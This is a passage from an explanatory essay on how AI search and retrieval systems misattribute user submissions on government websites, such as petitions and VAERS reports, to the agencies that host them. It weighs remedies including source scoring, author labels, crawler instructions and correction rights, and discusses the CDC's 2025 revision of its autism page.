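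Other systems learn the weights or let a model judge each document. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes one that scores each source by how much its documents contribute to answers, then retrieves more often from sources with higher scores. This avoids assuming that official sources are best. But if the system treats a whole website as one source, submissions will again share the agency's score. A document can also be useful for producing an answer without being true.

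*ReliableRAG* (2026) scores the credibility of each document from 0 to 10, which could in principle separate a petition from a report on the same site. The researchers tested this by having a language model write three misleading documents for each question, all supporting the same wrong answer. In one version of the test, a model scored the documents. In the other, the researchers gave every Wikipedia document a 10 and every misleading document a 1 to show the best the method could do. This second version leaves out the hard part, identifying the misleading documents, which a real system would have to do.

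A service can avoid scoring by searching only a collection that experts have chosen. Einarsson and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between coverage and trust, and in their test a small expert collection left many current questions unanswered. A collection chosen by type of document, like the guidance GOV.UK Chat uses, may offer a better balance for questions about public services, but it would be a poor choice for finding out what the public thinks.

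### Citations that name the author

An answer system could also keep a petition in its results but describe it accurately. It could write "a petition on Parliament's website claims" instead of "according to the UK Parliament", and add that Parliament has not endorsed the claim.

This could help. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) reports research suggesting that people may be more willing to share a false claim when it is attributed to an authoritative source. Removing a false attribution to the CDC might therefore reduce sharing, but nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of citation in AI answers. Readers could also ignore the description, as they often ignore disclaimers.

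An AI search answer must not claim more about a source than the evidence supports. A comment may carry a stolen name, as millions did in the net-neutrality case, so "a comment submitted under the name of" is safer than "Jane Smith wrote". The answer should also present credentials that nobody has checked as claims. This wording makes answers longer, so a company that values short, confident answers has a reason to cut it.

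### What agencies can change on their websites

Agencies know best which pages outsiders wrote. They can share this by keeping submissions at a separate address, as the White House did with petitions.whitehouse.gov. A separate address makes it easy to write a rule for those pages, but it does not help with software that checks only for ".gov" or gives a whole domain one rating.

An agency could go further and publish submissions on a site without a .gov address. The banner on US government websites identifies .gov sites as belonging to official government organisations, which describes the host but not the author of a submission. The banner also includes advice to share sensitive information only on official, secure websites, so someone reporting a medical problem has good reason to want a .gov address. The agency could collect reports on its .gov site and publish them elsewhere, but it would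 then have to run two sites, and old links would break.

Agencies can also use a "noindex" instruction to ask search engines to leave out uploaded files. The instruction can go in a web page's code, or the server can send it along with a PDF. This would remove much of the reward for spammers who use complaint forms to get files into search results. The files may still end up in training data, because "noindex" applies to search results. To keep them out of training data, the agency can block crawlers in its robots.txt file.

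The two instructions can interfere with each other. If robots.txt blocks Google's crawler from a file, the crawler never reads "noindex", and Google may still list the file's address if other sites link to it. To avoid this, the agency can block Common Crawl by name and let Google's crawler read "noindex". Crawlers can ignore both instructions. These measures are better suited to attachments that no staff member has looked at than to petitions, which people need to find in order to sign.

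Agencies could use machine-readable labels to identify who wrote a submission while keeping it findable. The US health department (HHS, 2026) already includes such labels in the code of its press releases. One release from October lists its creator as the Assistant Secretary for Public Affairs, its document type as "Press Release", and the dates when staff created and last changed it. Agencies could use the same fields on a petition to name a member of the public as its creator, but they would need another field to record what they had checked.

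David Rau, the communication specialist who described how AI systems confuse public bodies, proposes a registry of official statements that records who issued each one, where it applies and when. In Route Fifty's *Why government information gets reassigned by AI*, he argues that AI systems would have to infer less with such a registry. This is plausible, but he offers no test. Governing's *AI Is the New Front Door to Government. The Bots Need Help* recommends simpler steps, such as putting rules on stable web pages and showing when staff last updated them. These would help most with outdated guidance, but they require staff time that a small county may not have.

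Any such label helps only if other people's software reads it, and dataset builders commonly discard such information. An agency could also put the label in the visible text, for example by starting each petition with "A member of the public wrote this petition". A short sentence at the top is more likely to be copied with the petition than a notice on another page, though a cleaning program might still remove it because it appears on every petition.

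### Freilich's reforms

VAERS already has a disclaimer and a penalty for lying, both of which Freilich considers incomplete remedies. The disclaimer is incomplete because people may trust the host anyway.

The penalty does not apply to a doctor who truthfully reports that a patient died after a vaccination, or to a commentator who then counts that report as a death caused by the vaccine.

Freilich (2023), in *A legal scholar explains the need for government databases to retract information*, proposes ways to correct wrong information and to package the rest so that it misleads fewer people. To argue for correction, Freilich cites the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk, who fabricated data about cloned human embryos. The journal *Science* retracted Hwang's paper, but almost a decade later the US patent office granted him a patent on the same discredited discovery. The patent has no notice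 about the fraud.

Freilich and Soomi Kim looked for more such pairs, in which the same scientists had published the same information in a patent and in a paper that a journal later retracted. Citations to the papers fell steeply after the retractions, but citations to the patents did not. Freilich thinks this is probably because journals put a prominent notice on retracted papers. The difference is good evidence that a notice can change behaviour where a record without one does not. But part of it may arise because people often cite a patent to show that an idea is not new, and for that purpose it does not matter whether the experiment worked.

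Someone must also have the right to request corrections. The FDA publishes a list of patents that cover brand-name drugs, and a listing can delay cheaper generic versions. The brand-name manufacturers supply the entries, nobody checks them, and other people have few ways to get one removed. An agency that let outsiders request corrections would have to investigate their complaints, including those from competitors who just want a rival's entry gone.

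A prompt correction would do more for AI search than for models already in use. A search system can find a retraction notice the next time it fetches the page, but the notice will not change copies in existing datasets or models already trained on the old version.

Agencies could prevent some mistakes by showing context beside their data. For example, a VAERS results page could show the number of deaths expected by coincidence next to the number of reported deaths. The expected number would need adjusting for age and health, and critics would argue about the method, but a person or program copying the total would find the comparison beside it.

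In the Jotwell review, Price also says Freilich's options include making it harder to post, and concludes that all of them are partial solutions because agencies lack the capacity, will or legal power to do more. The right choice depends on the collection too. Requiring evidence before publication might suit a clinical trial registry better than an early-warning system, which needs people to report things they cannot yet prove.

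### What would excluding submissions cost?

Leaving all submissions out of training data and search would be the simplest remedy, but it would also remove a record of what citizens want from their governments. The training data would include the agency's case for a regulation but might contain none of the objections from the people it affects. Someone who asked why thousands of people opposed a rule could get an answer based entirely on the agency's summary.

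Exclusion could also hide early warnings. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Minimizing public susceptibility to misconceptions about the effects of vaccination* (2023) explains that open reporting to VAERS lets people detect rare side effects early and act on them. The reports about the first rotavirus vaccine are an example.

In *Cut Off at The Evidence Pass*, Caplan and Reiss rightly say that VAERS reports can at best start an inquiry and cannot prove harm. But they also write that the reports are "neither data nor evidence of harm", which is too strong. A report can be weak evidence and still be a good reason to look for better evidence. An AI system should be able to convey that, but it can't if its builders have removed every report. Excluding reports from a general chatbot would still be much less damaging than closing VAERS, because experts who look for side effects could still use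 the database.

An outsider may also be right when an agency is wrong. A search system that always ranks official text above text from the public will tend to hide the outsider's correction when people need it.

A dataset builder who wants to remove only fringe claims has to decide which claims are fringe. Techdirt's *Dear Senators Klobuchar & Lujan* (2024) criticises a bill that would have let a single political official define misinformation, because the definition could change radically with each administration. Trump had already nominated Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary when the article appeared, and Kennedy took office three months later. Under such a law, he could have classified mainstream vaccine advice as misinformation.

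Author labels avoid most of this dispute. Whether a petitioner or an agency wrote a text is usually a matter of fact, and people who disagree about vaccines can agree on the answer. They will still disagree about how much less weight a search company should give a petition. Publishing the weights would let outsiders criticise them, but it would also help people who want to manipulate the rankings.

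### When the agency itself makes the claim

Until 19 November 2025, the CDC's page on autism and vaccines correctly said that studies had found no link between the two. The CDC then changed the page to say that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism", as CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* reports. The new version accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link, but cited no new research, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

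The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed on the page with an asterisk. CBS News reported that a note at the bottom said the heading remained because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy. A program that extracted only the heading would get the opposite message from one that extracted the text below it. HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025) notes that some other CDC and FDA pages still rejected a link between vaccines and autism, so an AI system's answer could depend on which official page it retrieved.

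None of the remedies above would have caught the change. The text could change without a new address, which i-Base, an HIV information service, gives as www.cdc.gov/vaccine-safety/about/autism.html. A path-level rule would label both the old and new versions as the agency's own guidance. A retrieval system with fixed weights would give both 0.90, and "the CDC states" would be an accurate citation for either.

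The page's CDC address doesn't establish who wrote it. The Inquirer reported that it was unclear whether anyone at the CDC had taken part in the change or whether its parent department, HHS, had made it. Debra Houry, a former senior CDC official, had spoken to several of the agency's scientists, and none had known about the change. A label showing whether the agency's scientists or its political leaders were responsible for the page would have been informative, but those leaders would probably have had to approve the label.

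In an experiment published in *Science*, 2,989 US adults read the CDC's old text, its new text or neither. Those who read the new text judged vaccines to be riskier, were less inclined to get recommended vaccinations and trusted the CDC less, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*. The effect was similar whatever their politics. This is clearer evidence of an official website's influence than the earlier studies of mock-up health pages, but the experiment compared wordings, so it does not show whether the same words would have persuaded fewer people on another site.

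No published study appears to have examined how AI answers changed after the CDC revised its page. The nearest evidence is *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently rejected eleven vaccine myths, even when the user claimed to firmly believe them. This suggests that these models had learned the scientific consensus well, but it does not show how they would answer when given the new CDC page. Newer models may also behave differently.

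Researchers could still run the missing test with archived copies of the CDC page. They would ask a model the same question about vaccines and autism several times, giving it the old page, the new page or no page. They would then repeat the test with the new text under a blog's address, to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the CDC's name. They could also add a medical society's page that contradicts the CDC, since a real search would often return both.

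Some protections lie outside AI systems. Robert Böhm, who led the *Science* study, wants clear rules for reviewing health information before it goes on a government website. Courts can sometimes intervene too. The CDC removed thousands of pages early in Trump's second term and had to restore some under a court order (Hoffman, 2026). Archives that keep dated copies would also let a search system detect when an agency had reversed its position without citing new evidence.

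Knowing who wrote a claim does not show whether it is true. Larson's complaint on the HHS website, for example, is closer to the scientific consensus than the CDC page that Larson attacks. If every author were labeled correctly, the complaint would count as user-generated text and the CDC page as a government source. With the weights that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon used, the complaint would then have to match a question more than twice as closely as the CDC page to rank above it.
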